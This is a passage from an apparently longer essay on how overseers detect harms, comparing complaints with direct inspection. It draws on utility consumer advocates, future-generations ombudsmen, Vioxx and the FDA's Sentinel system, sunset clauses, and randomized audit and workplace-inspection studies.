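City complaint lines have a similar problem, which is difficult to measure because a city doesn't know about the fallen trees that nobody has reported. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-Reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2024), Zhi Liu, Uma Bhandaram and Nikhil Garg estimated it from repeat reports. After one resident has reported a tree, further reports of the same tree show how quickly people in that neighbourhood tend to report things. The researchers applied this method to more than 100,000 reports in New York and more than 900,000 in Chicago, and found substantial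 differences in reporting speed between neighbourhoods, which were associated with social and economic characteristics.

These differences matter even if every problem eventually gets reported. If residents of one neighbourhood report a given tree at an average rate of once every two days, and residents of another once every ten, the city will hear about it after an average of two days in the first and ten in the second. Even a crew that always leaves as soon as it gets the call will reach the second neighbourhood eight days later on average.

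### Victims who cannot complain at all

Better phone lines and protection from reprisals can't help a victim who is unable to complain. For a baby, an animal or a person not yet born, *c* is zero in the formula, so the chance of a complaint from the victims themselves is also zero, however many there are.

People who cannot complain need somebody else to speak for them. A young child usually has a parent who sees her every day and badly wants to protect her. The parent can do most of what an adult victim would do, unless the parent is causing the harm or doesn't know about it. For example, if a baby food contains a little too much lead, neither the parent nor the baby can taste it.

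Animals are harder to speak for. An owner may care for a dog as a parent does for a child, but a farmer can save money by keeping hens in cramped cages. Complaints about farm animals therefore have to come from somebody outside the business, such as a vet, a former employee or a charity, who may never see inside the building. Even an honest witness has to judge the hens' suffering from their behaviour.

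Someone who complains about a reservoir or a waste dump on behalf of people not yet born is predicting an injury, and the overseer can't inspect an injury that hasn't happened. Present-day owners and users of the land, meanwhile, can complain at once about anything that costs them money.

### What proxy complainants have achieved

Proxy complainants can also help people who could complain but have too little at stake to do so. The best evidence on how well they work concerns American electricity bills. In most states a public utility commission decides how much profit an electricity company may make and how to divide its costs among households, shops and factories. Before the 1970s, households that wanted a say had to organise and then persuade the commission to let them take part.

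From the 1970s, many states created *consumer advocates*, public offices with a legal right to represent customers in these hearings. An advocate gets the evidence the company files, can bring its own expert witnesses, and can appeal to the courts. In 2009 a typical office had 10 to 15 staff and a budget of $1 million to $2 million, according to *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013).

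Commonwealth Edison's request for higher rates in Illinois in 2006 shows how an advocate can affect a decision. The company asked for a return of 11 percent on its shareholders' investment. The Citizens Utility Board, which represents customers, hired an expert who calculated the return by a different method and testified that it should be much lower. The commission didn't adopt his figure, but it allowed only 10.045 percent, slightly less than the 10.19 percent its own staff had recommended.

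Fremeth and colleagues looked for the same effect in 1,349 rate reviews between 1980 and 2007. Commissions in states with an advocate allowed returns 0.45 percentage points lower on average, which cut the average company's operating income by about $7.9 million a year. Companies in these states were also 14 percentage points less likely to go through a review in a given year, a large difference given that the average company had a review only once every 3.6 years. Fremeth and colleagues think companies put off asking for increases because they expected a fight, and controlled their costs more tightly in the meantime.

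States that created advocates might have been tougher on utilities anyway. The study partly addresses this by comparing each state with itself over time. This comparison is limited because 17 of the 33 states with advocates had created them by the end of 1980. Another seven did so in 1981, which leaves about one year of earlier data for each of those seven. The researchers also used a statistical method meant to remove the influence of whatever led a state to create an advocate.

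If the estimates are about right, advocates get results that individual customers wouldn't. Spread over 500,000 customers, $7.9 million is about $16 each. That is too little for one customer to hire an expert witness over, but the total is several times the yearly budget of an advocate's office. Customers may not be better off by the full amount, because a company that earns less may also spend less on preventing blackouts. The study measured returns and prices, but not blackouts.

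Offices that represent future people have a much thinner record. Hungary's parliament created a separate ombudsman for future generations in 2007 and elected the environmental lawyer Sándor Fülöp to the post in 2008. He could investigate complaints about the environment, start inquiries himself, comment on bills and take part in court cases. But the complaints came from living people, who are more likely to write about a noisy road near their homes than about the groundwater in 2080. His power to start inquiries was therefore important, and it made his oversight partly a police patrol.

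The office lasted less than four years in that form. In 2010 a new government won a two-thirds majority, which allowed it to replace the constitution. From 2012 a single commissioner for fundamental rights replaced the separate ombudsmen, and the guardian of future generations became one of the commissioner's deputies, with much less freedom to act alone. The change affected other ombudsmen too, so it wasn't necessarily an attack on this one. The period is too short to tell whether the original office improved Hungary's long-term decisions.

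Wales has kept its office for longer. Under the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015, public bodies must consider the long-term effects of what they do, and a Future Generations Commissioner advises them and reviews their decisions. The commissioner can't overrule a public body, but the body must publish a response to the commissioner's recommendations and give reasons if it doesn't follow them.

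The best-known success that supporters claim for the office is the rejection of the M4 relief road, a motorway planned around Newport. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, argued against the road. In June 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected it, although the planning inspector who held the public inquiry had recommended it. Drakeford cited both the cost and the environmental damage, and environmental groups had campaigned against the road for years. Howe may have affected how much weight he gave the environment, but he could easily have made the same decision without her.

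The Act is also weaker in court than campaigners had hoped. In 2019 a High Court judge refused to let opponents of a school closure in the Afan Valley bring a challenge based partly on the Act, because she thought its duties were too general for a court to enforce that way. An American utility commission, by contrast, must base its decisions on the evidence before it, and a court can overturn a decision that ignores what the advocate proved. This legal difference probably explains more about the two records than the skill of the people in the jobs does.

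### Who chooses the proxy, and who checks it

Victims who can't complain can't appoint an advocate either, so others with their own interests make the choice. Holburn and Vanden Bergh (2006), in *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions*, studied why 31 states created utility advocates between 1970 and 1995. Rising fuel costs made this more likely, but politics had a larger effect. States under Democratic control were more likely to create an advocate, especially when recent election results suggested that the Democrats might soon lose power. Holburn and Vanden Bergh think these Democrats wanted to protect their supporters against the next government, which would have to pass a new law to abolish the office. The pattern was strongest for advocates who represented only households, which are poorly organised, and absent for advocates who represented industrial customers, which are already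 organised.

Politicians therefore had a selfish reason to create a proxy for people who couldn't easily organise, and those people still benefited. The protection also lasted. Fremeth and colleagues knew of no state that had abolished its advocate. But politicians have this reason only when the people being protected can vote. Future generations can't reward a party for looking after them, so a government loses little by weakening the office that represents them, as Hungary's government did.

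Whoever appoints the proxy can also influence whom it helps. Most utility advocates have a duty to represent all customers. Governors appoint the advocate in 15 states, and attorneys general in another seven. Fremeth and colleagues expected advocates appointed this way to favour households, because households vote, and found that household rates were lower relative to other rates in states with an advocate. Somebody has to cover the company's fixed costs, so shops and factories, which the advocate was also supposed to represent, probably paid for part of the households' gain.

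A proxy is also a delegate and can drift like any other. Someone has to notice the drift, and Olson's argument applies here too. A lazy utility advocate might cost each customer $16 a year, which, like the original overcharge, is too little to justify a letter to the governor. Customers get some protection from the appointing official, who faces an opponent at the next election, and from the hearings, where the utility has a strong incentive to expose the advocate's weak arguments.

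A rival is less useful as a check on an advocate when nobody knows what the advocate's clients want. A utility can challenge a consumer advocate's figures, but both sides agree that customers want lower bills. People in 2080 might be grateful that Wales protected the wetlands near Newport, or they might wish it had built the road. The Welsh commissioner for future generations has to guess, and can easily assume that future people will share the commissioner's own opinions. Welsh ministers appoint the commissioner, who may have to criticise them, and later ministers can choose someone whose guesses suit them better. Requiring a large majority of the legislature for the appointment, as Hungary does, makes it harder for one party to do this unless it holds such a majority itself.

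An auditor can check whether a proxy has spent its money properly, answered its letters and consulted widely, but for decisions like the Newport road it may take decades to learn whether the proxy made the right complaints. A partial remedy would be for the proxy to publish specific forecasts with its objections, such as how much traffic there will be in 2035 without the new road. People could then compare the forecast with the actual traffic in 2035 and decide how much to trust the proxy's next forecast.

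## Harms that surface late

Delay weakens complaints even when the victims can speak for themselves. From the 1940s until 1971, American doctors gave many pregnant women a synthetic hormone, diethylstilbestrol (DES), to try to prevent miscarriages. Some of these women's daughters developed a rare vaginal cancer, usually in their teens or early twenties. In 1971 doctors in Boston studied eight of these patients and found that seven of their mothers had taken DES while pregnant, while none of the 32 mothers in a comparison group had. The FDA warned against using the drug in pregnancy later that year.

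A daughter was unlikely to connect her illness with a prescription her mother had filled before she was born. The doctors made the connection because the cancer was so rare in young women that a handful of cases looked odd, and because the mothers remembered what they had taken.

### What delay does to a complaint

Evidence disappears with time. About 200 companies had made DES, and when the daughters of women who took it tried to sue, few could show which company had made their mothers' pills. In 1980 the California Supreme Court let them claim damages from the major manufacturers in proportion to market share, but this required relaxing the usual rule that a plaintiff must identify who injured her.

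Officials may also leave before a harm appears. If 15 percent of an agency's officials leave each year, someone who approves a harmful product today has only about a 20 percent chance of still being there in ten years (0.85 to the tenth power). If the overseer can penalize only officials still in post, the expected penalty for a harm that takes ten years to appear is about a fifth of what it would be if the harm were immediate.

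When a harm surfaces late, more people are exposed before anyone can complain. If 100,000 people start using a product each year and 1 percent of them fall ill ten years later, a million people will have used it by the time the first cases appear. About 10,000 of them will fall ill even if the overseer bans the product that day. Robodebt's victims noticed the harm at once and still waited nearly three years for the government to stop. With a delayed illness, the wait for the government to act starts only after people fall ill.

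Decisions also become harder to reverse as people adapt to them. Imagine that a council allows building on land that floods about once in thirty years. If it changes its mind in the first month, a developer loses some architect's fees. After 25 years the land holds 400 homes worth $300,000 each, and clearing it would mean buying them for $120 million. The homeowners might have opposed the plan if they had known about the floods, but now they have a strong reason to oppose its reversal. Even if a late complaint is correct about the original mistake, the council could be right to leave the homes where they are and build a flood wall.

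### Why voluntary reports miss common illnesses

Drug regulators use both complaints and inspection to look for late harms, sometimes for the same harm, so the two methods are easier to compare in drug regulation than in most fields. Of 222 new treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, 71 later had a safety event, meaning a withdrawal, a boxed warning or a safety announcement, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Pharmacovigilance for Neuropsychiatric Therapies*. The median time from approval to the event was 4.2 years. Medical devices can also show harms late. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* describes research by Mooghali and colleagues, who concluded that serious problems with high-risk devices often became apparent only after the devices had been used for longer than the main trials, which typically lasted six to nine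 months.

The complaints are *adverse-event reports*. A doctor or patient who suspects a drug caused an injury can report it to the regulator or to the manufacturer, which also files reports. *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* analysed more than 32 million reports in the FDA's newest database, and the World Health Organization's VigiBase collects reports from over 100 countries.

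Most injuries never get into these databases. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review by Hazell and Shakir of 37 studies from 12 countries, which found a median under-reporting rate of 94 percent. It also mentions documented cases of companies disguising the reactions they reported. Even dramatic injuries usually go unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis makes the skin come away in sheets and kills many patients. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* notes that Canada had 674 cases over six years, and that doctors and others reported only 4 percent of them.

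Yet 4 percent of 674 is 27 reports, which can be enough to prompt an investigation when the disease is this rare. Suppose a million people take a drug that causes a skin disease in 100 of them, and only about three would get the disease in a year without the drug. If doctors report 6 percent of the cases, the regulator gets six reports naming the same drug. Somebody will probably investigate, because if the drug didn't cause the disease, there would be only about three reports even if doctors reported every case.

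Suppose a different drug raises the yearly risk of a heart attack from 1.0 to 1.2 percent. A million users will have 12,000 heart attacks instead of 10,000, so this drug injures 20 times as many people as the first one. But a doctor with 50 patients on it will see a heart attack about every 20 months instead of every two years, which nobody would notice. Victims can't tell either, because only one in six heart attacks among the users is due to the drug, so a patient who blamed it would probably be wrong. In the earlier formula for the chance of a complaint, *a* is close to zero, so more victims barely raise that chance.

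### How many people an inspector must watch

An inspector can find the 2,000 extra cases without knowing which ones they are, by comparing users with similar people who don't take the drug. The groups have to be large, because the number of heart attacks varies by chance. A common rule for the number of people needed in each group is:

n = 16*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the average risk in the two groups and *d* is the difference between their risks. With that many people, a study using the usual statistical test has about an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. In the example, *p* is 0.011 and *d* is 0.002, so each group needs about 44,000 people. The expected number of heart attacks would then be 440 among non-users and 528 among users. The gap of 88 is nearly three times the typical chance variation of about 31.

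Because the rule divides by the square of *d*, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed. Detecting a rise from 1.0 to 1.1 percent would take about 166,000 people in each group. Few trials are close to this size, but health insurers and national health services already hold records on millions of people.

### Vioxx

The painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, is the best-known case of a drug that raised the risk of a common illness. The FDA approved it in May 1999. Its manufacturer, Merck, ran the VIGOR trial, in which 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or an older painkiller, naproxen. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* reports that Vioxx roughly halved the number of serious stomach injuries, but that more patients had heart attacks on Vioxx than on naproxen. The FDA received the results in June 2000.

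About 0.5 percent of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 percent on naproxen, or roughly 20 cases against four. A trial needs only about 3,000 people in each group to detect a difference that large, so this one was big enough. But it had no placebo group, and the investigators suggested that naproxen had protected patients' hearts. To explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four in five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. With only four cases in one group, however, the true difference could have been much smaller.

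In February 2001 the FDA prepared two reports on notifications of possible heart problems with Vioxx, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. Researchers urged the agency to demand further safety trials, but it required only precautions on the label. Warnings about heart attacks and strokes appeared there in April 2002. In September 2004 another trial, APPROVe, found more heart attacks and strokes among patients taking Vioxx than among those taking a placebo after 18 months of treatment. Merck withdrew the drug that month.

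Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, compared how soon inspection and complaints could have detected this harm. They used seven European databases of health records for inspection and VigiBase for complaints. The health records showed a strong association by the third quarter of 2000, when the risk of a heart attack was about 4.5 times as high during Vioxx use as without it. The complaints didn't cross the usual threshold for a warning until the last quarter of 2004, after Vioxx had left the market.

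VigiBase eventually held 2,422 reports of heart attacks with Vioxx as the suspected cause. About 93 percent of these heart attacks happened before the drug was withdrawn, but people reported them only after the risk had become public. Patadia and colleagues suggest that publicity made doctors readier to report, and that lawyers may have encouraged patients to do so. Either way, most complainants were repeating a warning they had heard from the regulator or the press.

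The four-year gap probably overstates inspection's lead over complaints. Researchers could have needed six months to a year to get the European data. The method didn't correct for other differences between users and non-users, and the estimated risk fell from 4.5 to about 2 as more data came in. VigiBase is also only one collection of complaints, and the FDA's reports of February 2001 suggest that American complaints had raised some concern much earlier.

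Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) got a more modest result from British general practitioners' records in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*. They compared 3,218 Vioxx users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure with 10,745 similar users who hadn't. People currently taking the drug had an 18 percent higher risk than those who had stopped, and the difference became statistically significant three years after the launch. They also compared each patient's use of Vioxx in the three months before the illness with their use in earlier periods. This method put the increase in risk at 83 percent and produced a signal after two years.

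Comparing patients with themselves removes differences such as smoking history, but it inflates the estimate of harm when a drug is becoming more popular, which matters most with a new drug. A patient is then more likely to be taking the drug this quarter than a year ago, whether or not it does any harm. Moslemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and they cite a Danish study that found the signal after about a year and a half with one method and three and a half years with another. Two to three years seems a fair guess for how long inspection would have taken to catch Vioxx, which was withdrawn after more than five.

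These researchers all knew which drug and illness to examine. An inspector in 2000 would have had to test many combinations, and if 1,000 harmless ones each had a 5 percent chance of looking suspicious, about 50 would. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* warns that success at finding established side effects in old records may not carry over to new side effects.

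An earlier signal might not have changed the FDA's decision either, since the agency already had the VIGOR results. But it would have helped settle what those results meant. The comparison in the European records was between Vioxx users and people not taking the drug, so a protective effect of naproxen couldn't easily have explained the difference.

How much harm the delay did is uncertain. Moslemzadeh and colleagues estimate 1.3 million extra heart attacks and strokes by multiplying APPROVe's rate of 16 per 1,000 patients by the 80 million people who used Vioxx. I think that is much too high, because many people took the drug only briefly, and in the British records the risk rose clearly only after three months of continuous use.

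### Sentinel

In 2007 Congress ordered the FDA to build a system that actively looks for harms. That system, Sentinel, mostly uses insurance claims. Each insurer keeps its own patients' records, runs the same program from the FDA's contractor, and returns summary results, which the contractor combines. In April 2024 Sentinel covered 128.7 million people whose records were still receiving new data, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025).

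Some of the FDA's work with Sentinel starts with a complaint. A medical journal published the case of a baby whose blood sugar dropped dangerously after treatment with nadolol, a beta-blocker. The FDA used Sentinel to examine how many children took beta-blockers and how often they had low blood sugar. Based on this and other evidence, it changed the labels for the whole class. A baby can't describe the symptoms, and one published case proves little, but the FDA learned from it where to inspect.

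Sentinel can also scan a drug's users for almost any illness without anyone first suspecting a link. The FDA tried this on three drugs in 2022, each with at least 25,000 new users, and has since made it routine. By the sample-size rule, 25,000 users and an equal comparison group are enough to reliably detect a rise in yearly risk from 1.0 to about 1.3 percent, but not to 1.2 percent. Testing many illnesses at once requires a stricter threshold, so the smallest rise the scans can reliably detect is larger than this. Two of the scans have produced alerts that the FDA looked into further, then closed without a full evaluation.

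The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), the minutes of a meeting with drug companies, lists Sentinel's totals since 2016 as 784 completed analyses, 12 changes to drug labels and one withdrawn product. Studies that find no problem are useful too, and 17 studies between 2022 and 2024 helped the FDA conclude that it didn't need to act. Both sets of figures come from the people who run or pay for Sentinel, and neither includes an estimate of what the FDA would have missed without it.

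The Sentinel System is weak at detecting slow harms. Its 2024 slides cite a review by Maro and colleagues, which found that the core system couldn't adequately study 197 of 330 safety concerns from 2016 to 2021, often because insurance claims lack clinical detail. Between 2022 and 2024, too short an observation period was one reason the system fell short in 25 cases. Most of the cases in which the illness took too long to appear involved cancer. When an American changes insurer, their old and new records may not be linked, so the system may never connect a drug taken in 2015 with a tumour found in 2027.

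### Remedies that don't wait for a complaint

An overseer can order a *follow-up study* when it approves a decision. American law lets the FDA require a drug's manufacturer to study a serious risk after approval, if the agency first finds that voluntary reports and Sentinel won't be enough. If Sentinel is enough, the FDA does the study itself. It did so for Stelara, an immune-suppressing drug that it approved for Crohn's disease in 2016. About seven years later, it concluded that the existing warning about serious infections was adequate.

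Such studies can be slow because enough people must first use the drug. Of the 12 drugs with Sentinel studies planned at approval and under way between 2022 and 2024, the FDA was still waiting to see whether enough people would use seven of them. A follow-up study also needs a comparison group, and if nearly every patient switches to the new drug, the few who don't are likely to be unusual.

*Staged adoption* avoids this by giving a policy to some people before others. Suppose a million patients could take the drug that raises heart attack risk from 1.0 to 1.2 percent, and a health service gives it to half of them, chosen at random, a year before the rest. It would expect about 6,000 heart attacks in the first half and 5,000 in the second. Because the groups were chosen at random, the drug almost certainly caused the difference. The waiting group could be as small as 44,000.

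The Gambia used this method to study a very slow effect. Between 1986 and 1990 it introduced infant vaccination against hepatitis B area by area in random order, because it couldn't start everywhere at once. About 60,000 babies received the vaccine and a similar number born in those years didn't. Hepatitis B can cause liver cancer decades later, so researchers arranged to follow both groups through the national cancer registry. They were looking for a benefit, but the same design would reveal a harm. The drawback is that people in the waiting group go without something that may well be good for them, for ten years if the harm takes ten years to appear.

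An overseer can also relax a rule in stages and check the results of one stage before starting the next. In 2002 the FDA allowed alosetron, a drug for severe irritable bowel syndrome, back on the market under a programme of restrictions, after reports of dangerous bowel damage. In 2016 it dropped some of the requirements, such as a special sticker on each prescription. The FDA then used Sentinel to measure the rate of bowel damage from 2016 to 2020, found it consistent with the rate on the label, and ended the programme. This evidence is weaker than the Gambian design provides, because there was no randomly chosen comparison group.

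### Do expiry dates lead to real review?

An *expiry date*, or sunset clause, ends a policy on a fixed day unless the overseer renews it. Normally a deadlock between House and Senate leaves an agency's policy in place, but if the policy has an expiry date, it lapses. Its supporters therefore have to make the case for keeping it, even if nobody has complained.

Sunset laws have a mixed record. Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and about three dozen states followed within a few years. Roughly a dozen later repealed or suspended theirs, partly because the reviews took up so much of legislators' time. Texas kept its law and gave the job to a commission with its own staff, which usually reviews each agency every 12 years. Several dozen agencies have closed or merged as a result. But an expiry date gives politicians something to bargain with. In 2017 the Texas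 legislature let an unrelated fight over which bathrooms transgender people could use hold up the bill renewing the state's medical board, and the governor had to call a special session to keep the board from expiring.

The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 is a better test for late harms, because the public couldn't see what the government was doing with it. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress held hearings, added some safeguards and made 14 of them permanent. It kept an expiry date for the other two, including one on access to business records, and extended that date four times between 2009 and 2011. Throughout those years the National Security Agency was using the business-records provision to collect the phone records of millions of Americans, and many members who voted for the extensions didn't know.

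In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked the programme to the press. When the provision next came up for renewal, in June 2015, Congress let it lapse for a day and then passed a law ending the bulk collection. The deadline wasn't the only pressure, since a federal appeals court had ruled against the programme the month before. But members had known little about the programme when they voted at earlier deadlines, and by 2015 they had learned what they were voting on through an alarm, Snowden's leak.

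Regular review can work without an expiry date if somebody collects the evidence. Clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia that doesn't respond to other treatment, can destroy the white blood cells that fight infection. From 2015 an FDA programme required doctors to document regular blood tests. The agency began a reassessment in 2023 as part of its routine review of such programmes, and Sentinel supplied data on how many patients were having the tests and how often their blood counts fell. In November 2024 the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 that the documentation wasn't necessary for safe use, and the programme ended in June 2025. Psychiatrists and patients' families had complained about it for years, so the routine review was probably not the only reason it ended.

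## What direct inspection finds and what it costs

An overseer can review a delegate's everyday decisions on its own schedule, as the FDA did with clozapine's restrictions. How much the overseer learns depends largely on how many decisions it inspects and how it picks them.

### How many decisions to inspect

Suppose a share *q* of the delegate's decisions break the rules, and the overseer inspects *n* decisions chosen at random. Each one has a chance of 1 − *q* of being sound, so the chance of finding at least one bad decision is:

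1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If 1 percent of decisions are bad, inspecting 300 gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad one. As a rule of thumb, if a share *q* of decisions is bad, the overseer needs about 3/*q* inspections to reach 95 percent. The total number of decisions hardly matters, so a sample of 300 works about as well for an agency that makes ten million decisions a year as for one that makes 30,000.

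The formula has the same form as the earlier one for the chance of a complaint, but the overseer can choose *n*, whereas it has little control over how many victims notice a harm and complain. Inspection also works equally well whether the victims are frightened, unaware of the harm or too young to write.

A patrol directly corrects very few bad decisions. If an agency makes 100,000 decisions and 1,000 of them are bad, 300 inspections find three on average and miss the other 997. Patrols are still useful because they deter delegates and let the overseer estimate how common bad decisions are.

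Patrols are also poor at finding rare disasters. If one decision in 10,000 is bad, 300 inspections have a 3 percent chance of finding one, and the overseer would need about 30,000 inspections for a 95 percent chance. If a bad decision seriously hurts someone, the victim will probably complain long before an inspector finds it.

The formula assumes that the inspector recognises every bad decision she sees. If she recognises only half of them, 300 inspections give her a 78 percent chance of finding at least one, instead of 95 percent, and she needs about 600 to get back to 95. If she can't recognise a certain kind of mistake at all, more inspections won't help her find it.

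It also assumes that the sample is random and that the delegate can't prepare for it. An inspector who reads the files an office manager picks for her sees the manager's best ones. A factory that knows the date of a visit can run its filters that day. Advance notice matters less when the delegate can't hide the evidence, as with a road built with too little rock.

### Auditors and villagers in Indonesia

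Olken (2007) tested inspection and something close to fire-alarm oversight on the same projects in *Monitoring Corruption*. The Indonesian government was giving villages in Java about $8,800 each, mostly to surface dirt roads with sand, rocks and gravel. An elected team in each village bought the materials, hired the workers and reported what it had spent. The government's audit agency normally checked about 4 percent of projects.

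Olken randomly chose some of 608 villages and told them, before building began, that the agency would certainly audit them. Separately, he randomly chose villages in which to raise attendance at the meetings where the team accounted for the money. Villagers in Java consider it rude to attend without an invitation, and the village head normally decides who gets one, so Olken's staff sent 300 or 500 invitations per meeting. In half of these villages they attached an anonymous comment form, and somebody read out a summary of the replies at the meeting.

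To measure theft, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and estimated how much material it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Nobody told the villagers about the engineers before they arrived. Olken also built four short test roads to measure how much material is lost when none is stolen.

About 28 percent of reported road spending was missing in villages that expected no special audit, compared with about 19 percent in villages that expected one. The estimated reduction ranges from 5 to 9 percentage points depending on the statistical method, and the lowest of these estimates could be due to chance. The threat of an audit seems to have caused the reduction, because the engineers measured the roads before the final audits, and villages that auditors had already visited during construction did no better than villages that had only been warned.

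The invitations brought about 15 more people to each meeting, an increase of roughly 40 percent, but total missing spending fell by only 2 or 3 points, which could easily be chance. This small average hides a large difference between wages and materials:

| | Estimated fall in missing wages | Estimated fall in missing materials |
|---|---|---|
| Certain audit | 4 to 9 points | 3 to 8 points |
| Invitations to meetings | 14 to 22 points | None |

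The separate estimates for audits are too imprecise to show that the invitations did better on wages, but the pattern fits Olson's argument about group size. A worker whose pay the team has pocketed can complain at a meeting and get his own money back. But missing gravel makes the road worse for the whole village, so no single villager has much reason to confront the team about it.

Olken considers another explanation, that villagers could see missing wages more easily than missing gravel. He thinks it less likely because villagers' suspicions matched overpriced materials but not missing wages. This evidence is fairly weak, since almost all the theft was in quantities rather than prices, and their suspicions didn't match missing quantities of materials either. His better evidence is that the invitations reduced missing wages less where more of the workers came from other villages and so couldn't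 attend.

The effect of the comment forms depended on who handed them out. When schools did, missing spending fell by 5 to 9 points, about as much as when an audit was certain. It didn't fall at all when neighbourhood heads handed them out, and the replies were more favourable to the project, probably because the heads gave the forms to their friends. This is one of several subgroup results, so it may be partly due to chance, but it suggests that complaints can work about as well as inspection when the people under suspicion don't control who gets to complain.

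### Random visits to dangerous workplaces

It is hard to tell whether ordinary inspections reduce injuries, because inspectors usually go where there has just been an accident or a complaint. Injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year even without a visit, so comparing the years before and after an inspection overstates its effect. Comparing inspected workplaces with others understates the effect, because the inspected ones were more dangerous to begin with.

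Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, avoided both problems by studying randomly assigned inspections. From 1996 to 2006, California's safety regulator used a lottery to choose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. The researchers compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected workplaces had 9.4 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower injury costs. Levine told a congressional subcommittee that the improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period they studied. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims because inspected firms often start keeping better safety logs, which can make injuries appear to rise.

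Levine also told the subcommittee that inspections had no detectable effect on employment, payroll or sales. But the plausible range for sales was from a fall of 8.4 percent to a rise of 8.8 percent, so the study could have missed a sizeable loss. His estimate that each inspection saves employers and their insurers $98,000 to $197,000 also calls for caution, because only about $33,000 of that is compensation over five years. The rest relies on a survey in which executives said that each dollar of direct costs brings another two to five dollars of indirect costs.

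OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, randomized inspections on a larger scale. It listed the workplaces with the highest reported injury rates, and where a local office couldn't visit them all, software picked a random subset. Workplaces learned they were on the list only when an inspector arrived. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9 percent reduction.

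The analysis that the researchers had committed to in advance produced a smaller estimate, 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection over four years, according to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a review by the trial's funder, Arnold Ventures. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Arnold Ventures calls the estimate conservative because inspectors later visited about a quarter of the workplaces that hadn't been picked for inspection. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, or about $1,400 per serious injury prevented on the higher estimate and $4,250 on the lower one. Both figures look like good value, although neither includes what employers spent on complying.

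Neither study estimates the effect of visits prompted by complaints, so the two don't compare inspection with complaints. They do show that inspectors can prevent harm at places chosen without waiting for a complaint, which matters because many injured or underpaid workers don't complain.

### When local knowledge beats a random sample

Random visits accomplished much less in India. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with an environmental regulator to double the rate of inspections at a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random. The experiment covered 960 industrial plants in the state of Gujarat, according to a summary of the same title by the research network J-PAL. The factories that received the extra inspections complied only slightly better.

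The regulator's staff chose which factories to inspect better than the lottery did. On their own, they visited half of the factories less than once a year and might visit the ones they expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would. This estimate comes from simulations with a model fitted to the experiment, so it depends on the model as well as the data. In a 2014 version of the paper, the researchers had similarly estimated that the average inspection in the group with extra random visits cost a factory only about half as much as a normal one, because random visits less often reached the extreme polluters.

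Staff don't have to guess very well for this to happen. Suppose ten of 100 factories are heavy polluters. Inspecting a heavy polluter cuts pollution by 30 tonnes, and inspecting any other factory cuts it by one. Ten random inspections reach one heavy polluter on average and cut pollution by 39 tonnes. A regulator whose ten choices include four heavy polluters cuts it by 126 tonnes, more than three times as much, even though most of its guesses were wrong. Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator they studied had poor information about pollution, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

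The American results look different partly because OSHA had already used what it knew to decide which workplaces went into those lotteries. Johnson and colleagues report that workplaces on its two target lists had averaged 12.8 and 7.0 injuries of the kind it tracked per 100 full-time workers, compared with 2.3 across the private sector. In Gujarat, the extra visits were spread over factories that the staff had often had good reason to leave alone.

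OSHA could probably have chosen workplaces better still. Johnson and colleagues trained machine-learning models on data from the lottery and estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where a visit would help most. Visiting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well. The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), by the same researchers, estimates that up to 16,000 fewer workers could have been injured over a decade. These estimates are based on past inspections, and OSHA didn't use the models to choose workplaces. But the gains were similar when the researchers trained the models only on data from 2001 to 2006 and tested them on later years, just as OSHA would have had to choose future inspections using past data.

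The models could estimate where inspections help only because a lottery had sent inspectors to some workplaces and not to similar ones. If staff had chosen every workplace, nobody could have separated the effect of a visit from the reasons for making it. Staff who never visit the factories they believe to be clean also won't find out which ones they are wrong about. Choosing sites by local knowledge works better when a few offenders do most of the damage and the inspectors have some idea who they are. A random sample works better when the inspectors' beliefs are out of date or corrupt, and only a random sample gives a fair estimate of how common violations are.

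### What patrols cost and how they fail

The most obvious problem with direct inspection is its cost. According to The Regulatory Review, OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1 percent of the workplaces they oversee each year, a pace at which the average workplace would be inspected less than once a century. Olken's audits were cheaper, at $335 each, and missing spending fell by about $468 per village. Counting taxes, villagers' time and the longer life of a better road, he estimated a net benefit of about $245 per village. Auditing half the villages might have deterred nearly as much theft for half the money, but he didn't test that.

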